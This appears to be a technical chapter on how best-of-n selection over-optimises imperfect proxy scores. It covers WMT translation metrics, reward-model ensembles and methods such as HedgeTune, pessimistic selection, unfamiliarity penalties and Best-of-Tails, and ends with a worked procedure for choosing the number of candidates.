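As the search lengthened, the proxy score rose while the judge's score and ChrF++ both fell, which is over-optimisation by those two measures. xCOMET, a metric related to the proxy, hardly changed, so a team that checked only xCOMET would have seen no problem. Chen and colleagues present the result as evidence that stopping early is safe, but for this model stopping early seems to have been better than continuing.

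The finding depends on the model and the test set. Searching all 512 candidates gave a worse judge's score than the shortest search in three of the six combinations and a better score in the other three. The differences were small enough for Chen and colleagues to treat the results as equivalent, except that the score worsened for Hy-MT2 on WMT24 and improved for Qwen3 on WMT25. The researchers also sampled at a high temperature, which makes improbable wording more common, so a pool of 512 probably contained more strange translations than usual.

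The three declines occurred in the combinations where the judge had initially rated the translations highest, and the three improvements occurred where it had rated them lowest. Six results are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern fits Kovacs and colleagues' explanation that selection by a metric helps weak translations more than strong ones.

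## Combining several systems or several scorers

Developers can draw candidates from several systems, which helps when one system rarely writes a good answer. If the candidates already include a good answer but the selection step doesn't pick it, it helps to score them with several metrics or reward models.

### Adding systems to the pool

Two systems usually make different mistakes, so pooling their answers makes it more likely that at least one is good. By choosing from a pool of other entries' fixes, the Stanford lab's coding system beat each of those entries.

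A second system can also introduce outputs that the scorer misjudges. Suppose system A writes translations worth 70, 80 or 90 points, and system B writes translations worth 50, 60 or 70. The scorer rates A's translations correctly but adds 30 points to all of B's because it overvalues B's style. With many candidates from A alone, selection returns a translation worth 90. With many candidates from both systems, it returns one of B's best, which scores 100 but is worth only 70. The scorer ranks each system's translations correctly, so testing its rankings on either system alone would not reveal the problem.

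Drawing more candidates from one system doesn't change the calibration curve, but adding another system does. A scorer that works well with 100 candidates from one model may therefore fail as soon as the pool includes candidates from a second model.

Pooling outputs from several systems also changes the baseline, because a random choice from the pool is, on average, worse than an output from the best system. A selection step that is only slightly better than chance can therefore do worse than using the best system alone.

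### A pool with weaker translators

Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (*In the Blind*, 2026) ran into this problem at WMT26, the 2026 machine translation competition. Many of the language pairs lacked human reference translations, so the team needed substitutes. Two closed models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and five smaller open models translated 3,277 documents under various prompts, giving up to 26 candidates per document. The final selection step relied mainly on MetricX, with a penalty for translations in the wrong language.

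The competition's human evaluators later scored many of the chosen translations out of 100:

| Source of the chosen translation | Segments | Human score | Gemini 3.1 Pro's entry on the same segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4,912 | 81.4 | 82.8 |
| One of the five open models | 2,541 | 65.2 | 82.5 |

Gemini's entry scored almost the same on both groups, so the second group was not harder to translate. Kanojia and colleagues estimate that always keeping a closed model's translation would have raised the overall score from 75.9 to about 81.3. This assumes that the closed models' candidates would have done as well relative to Gemini's entry on the second group as on the first.

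The estimate suggests over-optimisation, with the number of systems as the selection budget. Choosing from the whole pool improved the proxy, cutting the average MetricX error score from 4.49 for the best single closed system to 4.01, while quality probably fell. The evidence is indirect because the evaluators did not score a version chosen only from the closed models.

MetricX correctly gave three of the open models much worse scores than the closed models, so it did not favour open models in general. But it rated TranslateGemma, a specialised translation model, best of all seven models, and HY-MT, another specialised translation model, close behind the closed models. The human scores for the chosen translations, averaged by document, were 54.1 for TranslateGemma and 52.8 for HY-MT, compared with 79.0 for GPT-5.5 and 80.9 for Gemini.

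The metric's lack of context may explain part of this. Every document came with instructions on things like style and format, and WMT (2026) counted failure to follow them as a translation error. The two specialised models did not see these instructions, and the metrics did not account for them. The largest losses were on spoken material, where the models and metrics had an automatic transcript but the evaluators judged translations against the original video. A faithful translation of a transcription error could therefore get a good metric score and a poor human one. Kanojia and colleagues did not test this explanation.

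### The Amsterdam system

*UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes how a University of Amsterdam team avoided translation metrics altogether. The team first tested whether such metrics could choose among translations from different strong systems. They took about 200 English texts per target language, Chinese and Russian, from the previous year's competition. For each text, they drew eight human-rated translations at random from up to 18 systems.

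They compared six versions of standard metrics with language models acting as judges. A judge saw two translations at a time and picked the better one or declared a tie. It compared every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and the translation with the most wins minus losses came first. The table shows how often each method's first choice was also the human raters' favourite:

| Method | Into Chinese | Into Russian |
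|---|---|---|
| Random choice, if there is one favourite | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Standard metrics | 14.1% to 18.2% | 11.0% to 17.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash as judge | 20.2% | 36.0% |
| GPT-5.4 as judge | 19.7% | 36.0% |

The judges' advantage is clear for Russian, where Gemini picked the favourite for 72 of 200 texts and the best metric picked it for 35. For Chinese, the counts were 40 and 36 of 198, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap for Chinese is clearer when all pairs of translations in the ranking are counted. Gemini's share of correctly ordered pairs was 22 percentage points higher than its share of incorrectly ordered pairs, while for the best metric the difference was 5 points.

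Noise in the human ratings probably explains some of the misses. When several translations are good, small differences between raters can determine which one is rated highest, and the runner-up may be almost as good. Some of the systems had also used similar metrics in training or selection, which may have left fewer differences for the metrics to detect.

Wu and colleagues attribute the judges' success partly to comparing translations directly, which requires only a preference and not a score on a consistent scale. Their experiment cannot confirm this, because the judges were also much more capable models than the metrics and none of them scored translations one at a time. Pairwise judging alone was not enough. For Chinese, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave inconsistent verdicts on 51% of pairs when the order of the translations changed, compared with 13.5% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

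#### No gain is different from over-optimisation

Drawing more candidates does harm when the scorer gives poor candidates high scores, as MetricX did with TranslateGemma's candidates. If the scores are unrelated to quality, drawing more is wasteful but harmless, so a metric that picks the favourite no more often than chance is not necessarily causing over-optimisation.

An uninformative scorer can still be a poor choice, because selecting with it amounts to choosing at random. If eight systems average 75 in quality and the best of them averages 85, a team that replaces the best system with a random choice from the pool loses 10 points on average. The loss comes from pooling the systems, and it doesn't grow as the pool gets more candidates of the same kind.

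#### A judge that assesses its own translations

For the competition, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 each wrote eight translations of every text. Each model wrote its first translation from scratch and then revised it seven times, with instructions to improve it. Gemini 3.5 Flash picked the best translation from each set of eight, then compared each winner with the other model's eight translations to decide which to submit. This took 142 judgements per text, compared with 240 for a full tournament among all 16 translations.

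Gemini was therefore judging its own translations against GPT-5.4's. Kanojia and colleagues cite earlier research that found language models rate their own outputs above equally good ones from other models. Such a bias could decide which of the two winners the system submitted, though it would not affect the choice among GPT-5.4's translations. The test on the previous year's translations could not measure this bias, because Gemini 3.5 Flash had not written any of them.

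Kanojia and colleagues' comparisons imply that the Amsterdam entry's human scores averaged about 80.7 over the 16 language pairs they studied, compared with 82.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 80.2 for GPT-5.5. Wayfinder, which Machine Translate's *WMT26* programme lists as an "agentic ensemble-and-postcheck system", averaged about 82.6. Neither combination clearly beat the strongest single model.

These scores don't show how much the Amsterdam selection step helped. Measuring that would require human scores for single, unselected translations by Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4, which are different models from the two in the comparison. An automatic metric again rated the Amsterdam entry more favourably. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), the entry has an average rank of 5.0 across language pairs, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 10.5.

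### Merging parts of candidates

A system can combine the best parts of several candidates instead of choosing one complete candidate. *Don't Rank, Combine! Combining Machine Translation Hypotheses Using Quality Estimation* (Vernikos and Popescu-Belis, 2024) gives the example of a headline about a fire at a French chemical plant. One candidate has the right verb, "extinguished", but the less natural phrase "in French chemical plant". Another has the better preposition, "at", but the wrong verb, "cleared". Combining them could produce a satisfactory translation with both "extinguished" and "at".

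Their method, QE-fusion, works as follows:

1. Sample several translations from one model and start with the one that CometKiwi, a QE model, scores highest.
2. Find the words and phrases where the other candidates differ from it.
3. At each such place, try the alternatives, score the resulting sentences with CometKiwi and keep the best few.
4. After the last place, return the highest-scoring sentence.

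More than half of QE-fusion's translations matched none of the original candidates. With five candidates per sentence, QE-fusion beat beam search, QE reranking and MBR decoding in all but 5 of 56 comparisons. For English–German translation with Mistral-7B, for example, the COMET score was 83.4 with beam search, 84.3 with QE reranking and 85.0 with QE-fusion.

These gains may be inflated, because COMET and CometKiwi have the same training pipeline and probably share errors. BLEURT scores also rose, from 72.3 to 73.2 and 74.1, and Vernikos and Popescu-Belis found similar trends with BLEU and chrF, so the improvement is less likely to be only an artefact of COMET. These metrics don't replace human ratings, which did not confirm such gains in Kovacs and colleagues' study.

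Merging also makes the search more powerful than the number of candidates suggests. If five translations differ in six places, with three wordings at each, merging them can produce 729 sentences. QE-fusion tests only some of these, but unlike best-of-n it can easily reach sentences that the model would almost never write. If CometKiwi overrates a certain kind of phrase, QE-fusion can gather several such phrases in one sentence.

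### Adding scorers

Averaging several scores reduces errors that differ between scorers but leaves shared errors unchanged. For example, suppose half of all answers are good and score 2, while the other half are bad and score 0. Each scorer also mistakenly gives 4 extra points to 2% of the bad answers. With one scorer, those bad answers beat every good answer.

Now take the average of five scorers. If only one scorer overrates a bad answer, its average is 0.8, and if two do, it is 1.6. Both are below a good answer's score of 2, so a bad answer wins only if at least three scorers overrate it. The table shows how often this happens:

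| Number of candidates | One scorer | Five scorers, unrelated blind spots | Five scorers, one-tenth of each blind spot shared | Five scorers, identical blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 0.4% | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 4% | 64% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 32% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

If the scorers' blind spots are unrelated, averaging their scores makes failure rare at ordinary numbers of candidates (n), although a long enough search still finds answers that three scorers all overrate. If the scorers share even a tenth of their blind spots, five scorers with 1,000 candidates do about as badly as one scorer with 100.

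Ordinary noise follows a similar pattern. In the earlier normal-distribution model, quality and the scorer's error each had a variance of 1. If k scorers have errors with correlation ρ, the error of their average has variance

ρ + (1 − ρ)/k.

When one scorer selects from 100 candidates, the selected candidate has an average quality of 1.77. Five scorers raise this to 2.29 if their errors are independent, but only to 1.98 if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of scorers would raise it only to 2.05, the same as two scorers with independent errors.

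### Ensembles of reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment, but with groups of five reward models. The models in each group learned from the same comparisons and differed only in their random seeds, which affected the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples. A larger reward model acted as the gold model, and best-of-n used up to 12,500 candidates.

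The researchers combined the scores with conservative rules, which favour answers that all five models rate highly. These rules practically eliminated over-optimisation in best-of-n and improved the gold score by up to 70% over a single reward model. They also worked when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. Changing the seed was therefore enough to make many harmful errors differ between models.

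The gold model stood in for people, as in Gao and colleagues' experiment, so the results cannot show whether ensembles correct mistakes that all five members learned from the gold model's labels.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) looked for errors that reward models share. They fine-tuned five separately pretrained versions of the language model T5 as reward models, using five different seeds for each version. They then compared ensembles whose members had different pretraining with ensembles whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seed. They used the ensembles for both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, on tasks that included answering requests helpfully and summarising texts.

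Reward models with similar accuracy on ordinary test data often disagreed about the outputs that optimisation produced. Both kinds of ensemble did better than single reward models, and ensembles whose members had different pretraining did best. This fits the calculation above, since models with the same pretraining are likely to share more errors.

Even the more varied ensembles did not prevent every failure. Under reinforcement learning, the helpful assistant increasingly wrote its answers as lists, one summariser copied longer passages from the source, and another left out numbers. All the reward models in an ensemble gave higher scores to outputs with these habits, so the problem did not show up as disagreement between them. Selecting outputs with these ensembles would favour the same habits.

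### A shared error in three translation metrics

*In the Blind* reports a more recent test, which combined translation metrics instead of reward models. Before choosing a selection rule, Kanojia and colleagues measured how well each of three metrics ranked 37 systems compared with human ratings from the previous year, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. A weighted combination of all three metrics scored 0.26, which was lower than MetricX alone (0.29) but higher than CometKiwi (0.17) or xCOMET (0.12).

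The combination correlated slightly better with human ratings of individual translations than MetricX alone did (0.36 to 0.37, depending on the weights, compared with 0.35). Adding two weaker metrics therefore made little difference. CometKiwi and xCOMET are both based on COMET, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated metrics. Kovacs and colleagues' more successful combination included word-matching metrics as well as neural ones.

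All three metrics could also give high scores to fluent text in the wrong language. An early selection rule, which averaged the ranks from MetricX and CometKiwi, often chose such text. Of the 198 translations it chose for Kazakh, 51 were in Russian. For one film transcript, all three metrics gave their best score to a Russian candidate, so no weighting of them would have selected a Kazakh translation.

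Choosing the candidate that agreed most with the others did not solve the problem either. When Kanojia and colleagues applied this method, MBR decoding, to the three highest-ranked candidates, the number of chosen documents flagged as in the wrong language fell from 154 to 87 out of 3,277. If two of the three candidates were in Russian, each raised the other's score. A few of the flagged documents were false alarms, mostly Indonesian that the detection software mistook for Malay.

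A simple language detector solved a problem that adding more quality metrics would not have, because those metrics did not measure whether a translation was in the right language. Subtracting a penalty from the scores of candidates in the wrong language removed all the flagged cases and worsened the average MetricX score by only 0.05. It also shifted the selection for Kazakh and Armenian almost entirely to the two closed models, which wrote those languages better. In the human evaluation, the chosen translations scored 3.1 points below the average of six strong systems for Kazakh and 1.2 points below it for Armenian, compared with 5.9 points below it across all language pairs.

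## Ways to limit over-optimisation

Even a good combination of scorers can put the wrong outputs at the top of the ranking, and these errors matter more as the number of candidates grows. A system can limit the damage by selecting less aggressively, for example by drawing fewer candidates or sometimes passing over the top-scoring one. The difficulty is deciding how cautious to be, which a team can measure if it has evaluation scores for a sample of outputs. Otherwise, it has to guess which high scores to distrust.

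### Tuning on a sample of evaluation scores

With both proxy and evaluation scores for a sample of outputs, a team can find the point where another candidate stops helping. Khalaf and colleagues automate the search with an algorithm called HedgeTune. It replaces each proxy score with its quantile u, which gives an estimate of the calibration curve Q(u), and then finds the setting at which the expected evaluation score stops rising. For best-of-n, that is the n that solves

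∫₀¹ Q(u)(1 + n log u) uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0.

The factor 1 + n log u reflects how a larger n moves the winner up the ranking. In the earlier three-band example, where only 10% of the top-scoring 1% of answers were right, the solution is n = 19.7, so the best choice is n = 20.

HedgeTune can also tune soft best-of-n, which draws n candidates and returns one, chosen with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). At λ = 0 the choice is uniformly random, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. HedgeTune keeps n fixed and searches for the λ beyond which favouring high scores more strongly stops improving the true quality of the output.

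In the three-band example, suppose the system draws 1,000 candidates and uses their quantiles as scores. Ordinary best-of-n is then right 10% of the time, while soft best-of-n with λ = 20 is right about 69% of the time. Soft best-of-n thus compensates for drawing far too many candidates, but ordinary best-of-20 also reaches 69% with a fiftieth as many.

Khalaf and colleagues propose Best-of-Poisson, which is best-of-n with n set to one plus a random draw from a Poisson distribution with mean μ. Its appeal is theoretical. When scores are quantiles, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the smallest possible for the same average proxy score. Reaching that minimum exactly would require reweighting all the model's outputs by e^(λ × score), which is impractical.

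This doesn't make it better at avoiding over-optimisation. Its expected evaluation score is an average of the best-of-n results for the values of n it draws, so the score cannot exceed the largest of those results. In the three-band example, its best result is 68.8%, compared with 69.4% for best-of-20.

In Khalaf and colleagues' test with a deliberately flawed proxy, soft selection gained 10% over best-of-n with the same number of candidates. This doesn't show that soft selection beats best-of-n with a well-chosen n. In a more realistic test, they trained small proxies on preference labels from AlpacaRM, an established reward model, and in some runs a quarter of the labels were wrong. They scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. When the gold score rose and then fell, tuning n, μ or λ kept the system near the peak. When a proxy was misleading from the start, the best λ was zero, which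 means ignoring the proxy.

HedgeTune needs evaluation scores only once, for calibration. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them from a language-model judge or a reward model too expensive for everyday use, but the tuned setting will then reflect that evaluator's mistakes. HedgeTune can also select a setting at a trough in the evaluation score instead of the peak. A team can avoid this error by plotting the whole curve from the same data.

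### Testing the limit on other questions

The n that looks best on one sample may owe part of its lead to luck. Gui and colleagues therefore chose a limit on one half of the prompts and measured its benefit on the other half, using the public collections with 32 answers per prompt:

1. On the first half, check whether the four highest-scoring answers are correct less often than the average answer.
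2. If they are, set n to the value that gives the highest accuracy on that half. Otherwise keep n = 32.
3. Apply this n to the second half, then swap the halves and repeat.

In the six cases where a reward model's top answers were worse than average, accuracy fell by an average of 9.3 percentage points between each case's best n and n = 32. The limit recovered nearly all of this loss, raising accuracy by 9.2 points over best-of-32. A rank-based form of soft best-of-n also gained 9.2 points.

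Most of this gain came from not using the reward model. In four of the six cases the best n was 1, so a team following the procedure would learn that its reward model was unsuitable for the task. Across all 65 combinations of benchmark and reward model, the average gain was only 0.9 points, because most combinations needed no limit on n.

The procedure assumes that future questions resemble the tested ones, and it cannot certify any n beyond the size of the pool.

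### Pessimism about high scores

Without evaluation scores, a team can still assume that some high proxy scores are wrong and discount them, which reinforcement learning researchers call pessimism. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) works out when pessimism should help.

Their analysis starts from the proxy's typical error ε, the square root of its average squared error over the model's ordinary outputs. Best-of-n makes any given output at most n times as likely, so the average squared error among selected outputs is at most nε², and the average error is at most ε√n, which grows with n. In the earlier example, a trick appears in one answer in a thousand. If those answers are worthless but score 1, and every other score is exact, ε is only about 0.03, but best-of-1,000 still returns an answer with the trick 63% of the time.

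A small n has its own cost, because the pool may contain no good answer. How many candidates the system needs depends on coverage, written C, which measures how rarely the model writes the answers that an ideal selection step would return. If good answers make up a tenth of the model's outputs and the ideal step picks among them at random, C is 10. For scores between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n falls short of the ideal by at most

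C/n + ε√n.

The best n is then around (C/ε)^(2/3), and the shortfall is around (Cε²)^(1/3). The best possible selection rule would have a shortfall of around √(Cε²). With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the two shortfalls are about 0.10 and 0.03.

Huang and colleagues prove that a small average error in the scorer is not enough to make a large n safe in best-of-n. For each n, they construct a problem in which the shortfall is about ε√n. This is a worst-case result, so their statement that best-of-n provably degrades when n is large doesn't apply to every scorer. Scorers with independent Gaussian errors, for example, never fail, however large n is.

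#### The pessimistic rule

The method that Huang and colleagues propose, InferenceTimePessimism, gives each candidate the weight

max(0, (score − c)/β),

where β sets the degree of pessimism and the cutoff c makes the weights average 1. Candidates below the cutoff have no chance of selection, and above it the chance rises in a straight line. For example, take five candidates with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, and set β to 0.24. The cutoff is then 0.4, and the rule returns the top three candidates with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6.

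For a fixed β, selection can make an output at most roughly 1/β times as likely, however many candidates the system draws. Drawing more candidates can therefore lower quality only to a certain limit. With the ideal β, the rule's shortfall is within a constant factor of the best possible.

The table shows results for Mistral-7B, a small language model, with four reward models. The figures are percentage changes from the accuracy of a single answer.

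| Reward model | GSM8K, pessimism | GSM8K, best-of-8,192 | MATH, pessimism | MATH, best-of-8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | +4% | −12% | +10% | −20% |
| Gemma-RM | +25% | +22% | +46% | +47% |
| Llama-RM | +57% | +58% | +130% | +133% |
| ARMO-RM | +53% | +64% | +91% | +102% |

Pessimism prevented a loss with OASST, the smallest of the reward models. With ARMO-RM, which was much more reliable, it reduced the gain on GSM8K by about a sixth. This comparison favours pessimism, because Huang and colleagues used the best β for each case but a very large, untuned n for best-of-n. The ideal β depends on ε and C, which a team usually doesn't know, so tuning it well still requires evaluation scores. When the researchers also tuned n, best-of-n performed about as well as pessimism. They think this is because each answer was either right or wrong, a case in which their theory predicts that best-of-n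 with a good n is close to optimal.

### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Pessimism of this kind holds back every high score, including the correct ones. *From Curiosity to Caution* instead lowers the scores of answers that look unfamiliar. The method, called caution, reverses a technique for making learning agents explore, in which an agent earns a bonus for reaching situations it cannot predict. It works as follows:

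1. Have the language model answer a set of training questions. Nobody needs to label the answers.
2. Train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on those answers.
3. For each new candidate, measure the network's prediction error. A large error suggests an unusual answer.
4. Subtract a multiple of this error from the proxy score and return the candidate with the highest result.

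The researchers tested caution with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and the OASST reward model. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K questions. Each cell shows the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512:

| Test set | Proxy score alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 81.3% → 80.3% | 82.6% → 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 12.3% → 10.1% |
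| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 22.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

On GSM8K, caution was 9.6 points better than best-of-n at n = 512, and 3.3 points better when each method used its best n. The paper also reports a 15.5% gain, but this is a relative figure that compares caution's highest accuracy with the proxy's accuracy at n = 512. The paper describes caution's accuracy as rising throughout, but the table shows a drop of 1.5 points from the peak. On BigBench-Hard, a varied set of difficult reasoning tasks, the combined score lost 7.5 points.

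On the two harder test sets, choosing the most familiar-looking answer with the penalty alone worked better than combining the penalty with the reward model.

Caution may work partly by penalising answers in the wrong format. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model ranked a wrong answer to a word problem first out of 1,000. The answer was long and orderly but didn't end in the required format, and caution moved it down to 996th. A simple format check might also have rejected it.

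The method assumes that overrated answers are unusual and good ones are typical, so it will miss a common type of error and penalise a correct answer that takes an original route. Accuracy also depends on the weight given to the penalty. At n = 512 on GSM8K, it was 72.5% when the penalty made up a fifth of the combined score and 81.0% when it made up four-fifths. According to the paper, the best weight will probably vary with the task and the reward model, and retuning it requires evaluation scores.

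### Adapting to the shape of the scores

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, use the proxy scores themselves to decide how aggressive to be on each question. They first rescale the scores to lie between 0 and 1. They then take the K highest of the n scores, where K is the square root of n, and compute

κ = average of log[(1 − s₍K+1₎)/(1 − sⱼ)],

where sⱼ is the j-th highest score and s₍K+1₎ is the highest score outside the top K. A large κ means that the top scores come very close to the maximum. The selection step then gives a candidate with score s the weight

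[1 + (α − 1)s/λ]^(1/(α − 1)), with α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀).

As κ increases, α rises from close to 1 to close to 2. At small κ the rule behaves like soft best-of-n, with weights that grow exponentially, while at large κ the weights grow only linearly. The constant κ₀ sets the midpoint between the two.

Hsu and colleagues call a large κ a heavy tail, meaning only that many scores lie near the maximum, whether or not they are correct. In Gui and colleagues' theory, "heavy-tailed" describes the errors instead.

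In tests with up to 1,024 candidates on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and everyday instructions, Best-of-Tails generally avoided the falls seen with best-of-n and reached higher evaluation scores than a pessimistic rule. Part of its advantage over that rule may come from the rule being weaker than Huang and colleagues' method. The rule weighted candidates in proportion to their scores, with no cutoff and no setting that could make it more selective. Among the five candidates in the earlier example, it would return the top-scoring one only a third of the time.

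Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that κ is unreliable with fewer than 50 candidates, and that K and κ₀ need validation.

### Can the scores alone reveal a bad top?

The obvious objection to Best-of-Tails is that the distribution of scores contains no information about which scores are wrong. The three-band example makes the point exactly. Keep every score the same, but change the share of right answers in the top 1% from 10% to 90%:

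| | Top 1% mostly wrong | Top 1% mostly right |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-20 | 69% | 84% |
| Best-of-100 | 39% | 90% |

The system should stop at 20 candidates with the flawed scorer and continue with the sound one. A rule that uses only the scores gives the same result in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

Such a rule could still work in practice if badly scored questions tended to have a recognisable pattern of scores. Gui and colleagues tested whether one simple pattern, the spread of the top scores, predicts where limiting n would clearly help. They measured how often a case where a limit helped ranked above one where it didn't, so guessing would give 50%. The spread scored 36% (confidence interval 13% to 59%), while a measure that used correctness labels for the top answers scored 98%.

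This supports the objection, but a limit clearly helped in only nine of 130 tests, and the spread is not the same as κ. The data lacked the information needed to test Best-of-Tails directly. The method's good results might mean that κ does carry some information about errors, or that a moderately aggressive rule suits most of the reward models tested, whatever the shape of their scores.

Caution uses more than the scores, though it has a similar limit. Its prediction error shows that an answer is unusual, but whether unusual answers are bad depends on the task.

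### Staying close to typical outputs

Jinnai and colleagues' regularised best-of-n adds a bonus to each candidate's proxy score, equal to a weight times the candidate's average similarity to the others. MBR decoding maximises this average similarity alone. Jinnai and colleagues report that the combination did better than both best-of-n and MBR decoding on AlpacaFarm.

In the earlier example, "Der Zug fährt um halb neun", the correct translation scored 0.15 higher on QE than the most typical one, which had the wrong time, but 0.20 lower on average similarity. Regularised best-of-n returns the correct translation if the weight is below 0.75 and the wrong one if it is above. The method therefore protects against a single strange answer with an inflated score, but not against a mistake that many candidates share. It also has to compare every pair of candidates, which *From Curiosity to Caution*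 describes as impractical for even moderate n.

Soft best-of-n limits how far selection can move from typical outputs without comparing candidates. If scores lie between 0 and 1, a candidate's weight is at most e^λ times that of any other. Selection can therefore make an output at most

n e^λ/(e^λ + n − 1)

times as likely, which is never more than n or e^λ. With λ = 3, the factor stays below about 20 for a pool of any size. By the same reasoning as for best-of-n, the average error among selected outputs is then at most about 4.5ε.

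A fixed λ doesn't guarantee a good result. The common outputs may be the overrated ones, and the best λ can change with the type of error, as it did in the robot experiments. A low λ also wastes much of a large pool.

### The price of holding back

All these methods reduce the benefit of selection when the proxy is sound. In the three-band example, stopping at 20 candidates instead of 100 gains 30 points if the top 1% is mostly wrong and loses 6 points if it is mostly right. Stopping early is therefore worthwhile if the top 1% has more than about a one-in-six chance of being mostly wrong. With a threshold that low, a team with no evidence about its scorer might reasonably stop early, but a team whose tests show the top answers to be reliable would lose accuracy by doing so.

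Labels are valuable because they let a team limit optimisation only where needed. In Gui and colleagues' tests, applying soft selection to all 65 combinations gained 0.7 points on average, with a confidence interval that just included zero. The limit on n changed only the combinations flagged as risky, and its gain of 0.9 points was statistically clear. There was no statistically clear difference between the two methods.

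### Setting n for a new task

Suppose a company wants to use a public reward model to choose its system's answers to customers' questions about refunds. It can generate at most 64 candidate answers per question. The results in the following procedure are invented.

1. **Choose an independent evaluation.** Staff judge whether each answer is correct under the refund policy, without seeing its proxy score or the value of n that produced it. A related reward model would be a poor substitute, because it might share the proxy's errors.

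2. **Split the questions.** The team collects 400 real questions and sets aside 200 for the final test.

3. **Generate and score.** For each of the first 200 questions, the system writes 64 answers and the reward model scores them all.

4. **Label only the winners.** Staff judge the top-scoring answer among the first 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 candidates. Each time the pool doubles, the winner changes with probability one-half, so this takes about four judgements per question. That makes 800 in total, compared with 12,800 for labelling every answer, although the resulting curve is noisier.

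5. **Choose the smallest n that does about as well as the best.** Suppose the results are:

| n | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 58% | 65% | 70% | 73% | 74% | 72% | 67% |

Selecting from 16 outputs gives only two more correct answers than selecting from 8. If the two selected outputs differ in correctness on a tenth of the questions, the standard error of the difference is 2.2 percentage points, so the lead could easily be due to chance. The team chooses n = 8, which requires generating half as many outputs.

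6. **Read the failures.** The team looks at questions where a correct answer won at n = 8 and a wrong one won at n = 64. If the wrong answers share an obvious fault, such as quoting an outdated policy, a simple filter may remove it. Filtering changes the ranking, so the team then repeats steps 4 and 5. If the faults vary, a second scorer with different weaknesses may help more.

7. **Test on the questions set aside.** Staff compare single answers with the winners at n = 8 and n = 64. If n = 8 doesn't clearly beat a single answer, the team should collect more labels or drop the reward model. With 200 questions, the margin of error on this comparison is around 8 points, enough to confirm a gain of 15 points but not one of 3.

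A team that cannot label anything should keep n small. Four or eight candidates often bring most of the available gain, and so few are unlikely to include one that the scorer overrates because of a rare flaw. But a small n doesn't protect against a reward model that prefers wrong answers from the start, as several of those tested on short Python programs did. Even 50 labelled questions would probably expose the worst of these models.

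The company should measure the curve again if it changes the generator, the type of question or the reward model. Retraining the reward model on more comparisons counts as a change.
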